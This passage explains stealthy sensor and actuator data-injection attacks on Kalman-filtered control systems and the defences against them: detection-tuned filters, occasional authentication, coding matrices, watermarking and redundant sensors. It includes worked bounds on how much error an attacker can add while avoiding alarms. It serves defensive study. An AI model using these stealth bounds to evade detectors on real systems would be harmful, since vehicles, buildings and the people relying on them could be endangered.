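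None of these tasks used camera images. The earlier SHIFT-I attack has a similar aim for images, but nobody has shown that its KL divergence is small.

### How much damage a given detectability allows

In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) calculated the exact trade-off between damage and detectability for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Their attacker changes the controller's actions on the way to the motors and doesn't tamper with the sensors, so this is not an observation attack. The Kalman filter's estimates still get worse, because it predicts with the intended actions.

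They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector that keeps its detection rate above some fixed level can make its false-alarm rate shrink faster than e^(−εk) in the long run, where k is the number of readings. An attack can be ε-stealthy only if KL(P′‖P), averaged over the readings, is at most ε. Franzmeyer and colleagues' definition uses the opposite order, KL(P‖P′).

Suppose there is one sensor and the attack multiplies the variance of the innovations by r, while leaving them Gaussian and independent. The divergence per reading is then (r − 1 − ln r)/2. Setting this equal to ε gives the largest r for which the attack is still ε-stealthy, and Bai and colleagues prove that no ε-stealthy attack does more damage than the one with this r. The next table applies the formula to the earlier scalar example, where the filter's normal prediction error has variance 1. The last column uses e^(−εk) and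 is only a rough guide.

| ε per reading | Innovation variance multiplied by | Variance of prediction error | Readings before false alarms can fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.43 | About 460 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 2.54 | About 46 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 8.0 | About 5 |

For small ε, the added error variance grows with the square root of ε, so an attacker who wants to double it must become four times as detectable. The attacker must know the model and the intended actions to reach the limit, but seeing the true state gives no further advantage.

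The proof also distinguishes two detectable effects of an attack: the innovations can have the wrong distribution, or each one can become partly predictable from earlier ones. A single-reading gate checks only the size of each innovation, so it misses the predictability.

Bai and colleagues prove that when ε is zero, an attacker who changes only the actions cannot increase the error at all. Such an attacker does not tamper with the sensor, so each innovation is the filter's true prediction error plus sensor noise, and the error can't grow unless the innovations grow too. An attacker who writes the readings can break that link, so the guarantee does not cover the reversed innovations of the previous section, which look normal while the error keeps growing.

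### A filter designed for detection

The best filter for estimating a state is not always the best for detecting an attack. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, study an attacker who adds a constant error to some of the sensors. For each filter gain, they find the error pattern that is hardest to detect among those that do a certain amount of harm. They then choose the gain that makes this hardest case as detectable as possible.

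The Kalman filter is provably the best choice at the moment an attack begins, because its innovations are the smallest in normal operation and a sudden error stands out. Afterwards, however, it follows the false readings and the innovations shrink. A filter that gives new readings less weight follows them less closely, so the error stays visible.

A scalar example with F = 0.9 and the usual noise variances shows the trade-off. The Kalman gain is 0.47. If an attacker adds 6 to every reading, the innovations eventually average only 1.15, and a 99 per cent gate raises an alarm at about 4 per cent of readings. Lowering the gain to 0.1 raises the average innovation to 3.2 and the alarm rate to 28 per cent. The low-gain filter estimates less accurately, with an error variance of 1.48 compared with 0.88, so a designer would use it only as a detector and keep the Kalman filter for control.

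Dong and Teixeira simulated a six-room building and let the false offset build up slowly in four of its five temperature sensors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, the Kalman filter took 43.7 readings on average to raise the alarm. A filter designed to detect an attack one step after it begins took 29.2, and one designed to detect attacks in the long run took 25.0.

The new filters depend more on an accurate model. With model errors of up to 20 per cent, the false-alarm rate rose to 4 per cent for the Kalman filter and 8 per cent for the long-run filter. In the earlier random walk with F = 1, no gain can expose a constant offset indefinitely, because every stable filter that uses the sensor eventually absorbs the offset.

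### Authenticating some of the readings

Cryptography can help if the attacker changes readings on their way from the sensor to the controller. The sensor attaches a message authentication code, a short string calculated from the reading and a secret key. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for a false reading. But a basic message on a car's internal network carries only 64 bits of data, so there may not be room to attach a code to every reading.

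Jovanov and Pajic (2017) prove in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* that occasional authentication of sensor readings can keep an attacker's effect on the average estimation error within a fixed limit, as long as blocks of authenticated readings arrive at regular enough intervals. They assume a linear system with a Kalman filter and a detector that adds up squared innovations. The attacker knows the authentication schedule and may control every sensor at other times, but may raise the alarm probability only slightly.

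The required block length is the number of consecutive readings the filter needs to determine the state or the number of eigenvalues of F with magnitude 1 or more, whichever is smaller. For the random walk, a single reading is enough. For a vehicle with an unknown position and a roughly constant speed, both numbers are 2 if the sensor measures only position. The filter needs two readings because it can't determine speed from one position.

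Suppose an attacker on the scalar random walk is willing to raise the gate's alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent. This limits the average shift in each innovation to 0.71, so each reading can move the estimate by about 0.35. Without authentication, 100 readings can move it by 35. If every tenth reading is authenticated, the attacker can't alter that reading, and its innovation contains the whole accumulated error. The attacker therefore has to undo most of the error before each authenticated reading, and the added error never exceeds about 2.1.

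A limit is useful only if it is small enough for the task, so Jovanov and Pajic also show how to calculate the reachable errors and choose a schedule. They report satisfactory control in three automotive case studies with fewer than 10 per cent of messages authenticated.

A perfect illusory attack also fails against this defence unless the invented world matches the real one at every authenticated reading. But the guarantee holds only if the key stays secret and the sensor's readings are correct before they are authenticated. If someone transmits a false GPS signal to a receiver, the receiver will authenticate the wrong position.

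### Coding the readings

*Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* proposes a lower-overhead method that needs no extra bits. The sensors multiply their vector of readings by a secret invertible matrix E before sending it, and the controller multiplies what it receives by E⁻¹. Genuine readings come through unchanged. If an attacker adds a vector y to the transmitted readings, the decoded readings contain an error of E⁻¹y, which the attacker did not plan.

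Suppose two sensors both measure the distance to an obstacle. Without the code, an attacker can add 6 m to both, and they still agree. If E rotates the pair of readings by 90 degrees, decoding turns the same attack into +6 m on one sensor and −6 m on the other, so they disagree by 12 m. With one sensor, a fixed code could only rescale the error, and a false displacement that follows the system's dynamics would still follow them after rescaling. The code therefore needs several sensors.

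The paper gives conditions on the coding matrix E under which a previously stealthy attack makes the innovations grow without limit, and an algorithm for finding matrices that meet them. The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't know E and the sensors code their readings before anyone can alter them. An attacker who watches enough readings and actions may be able to estimate E, so the paper recommends changing it from time to time. A fixed code also doesn't protect against an attacker who records coded readings and resends them later, because they still decode correctly.

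### Watermarking the actions

Physical watermarking can expose replayed sensor readings. The controller adds a small, secret random change to each action, and genuine readings must show its effect. Replayed readings can be detected because they show the effects of earlier changes.

In the scalar random walk, suppose the pushes have variance 1 and the filter includes them in its predictions. If an attacker replays an old recording, the innovation variance settles at about 4.7 instead of 2, and a 99 per cent gate raises an alarm at 9 per cent of readings instead of 1 per cent. Without the pushes, the innovations would look normal again once the initial jump had faded. However, the pushes disturb the system all the time, and stronger pushes disturb it more.

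Watermarking doesn't help against every false reading. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* proves that no added action makes it easier for a Kalman filter with a chi-squared test to detect an attacker who adds a planned error to the genuine readings. The added action affects both the readings and the filter's prediction, so its effect cancels out when the two are compared. An illusory attacker who sees the controller's actions can also include the added ones in the simulated world. Watermarking therefore works best against an attacker who can't observe the actions or can't calculate their effects in time.

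### Using sensors the attacker does not control

Redundant sensors can help even when the attacker spoofs a sensor directly. If three sensors measure the same distance and at most one gives a false reading, the middle reading always lies within the range of the correct readings, however far off the false one is.

Secure state estimation extends this idea to sensors that measure different things. It looks for a state that agrees with all but a few of the sensors over a stretch of time. Suppose the attacker can control any q sensors. If two different states would give the same readings on all but 2q sensors, the attacker could falsify q of those 2q in one state and the other q in the other state, and the controller would receive identical readings. The state must therefore be determined by the sensors that remain after any 2q are removed. If this holds and the sensors not under attack give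 exact readings, the true state is the only one that agrees with all but q sensors, so the controller can recover it exactly.

Jovanov and Pajic say the usual requirement is that at least half of the sensors are free of tampering. With identical sensors, exactly half is not enough. If one of two sensors reads 30 m and the other 36 m, there is no way to tell from the readings which is false. Searching for the honest sensors can also be slow. If five of 20 sensors may be false, there are 15,504 possible sets of five to consider.

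The number of sensors is a misleading measure of protection if one attack can affect several at once. Three cameras that feed the same neural network may all miss the same altered road sign. Using different types of sensor doesn't guarantee independence either. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite 2021 work by Yulong Cao and colleagues on physical attacks against driving systems that combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance with lasers. If the designer can't rule out such an attack, the controller can leave larger safety margins where a false reading would be most dangerous, as the modified safety filter in *GUARDIAN* did.
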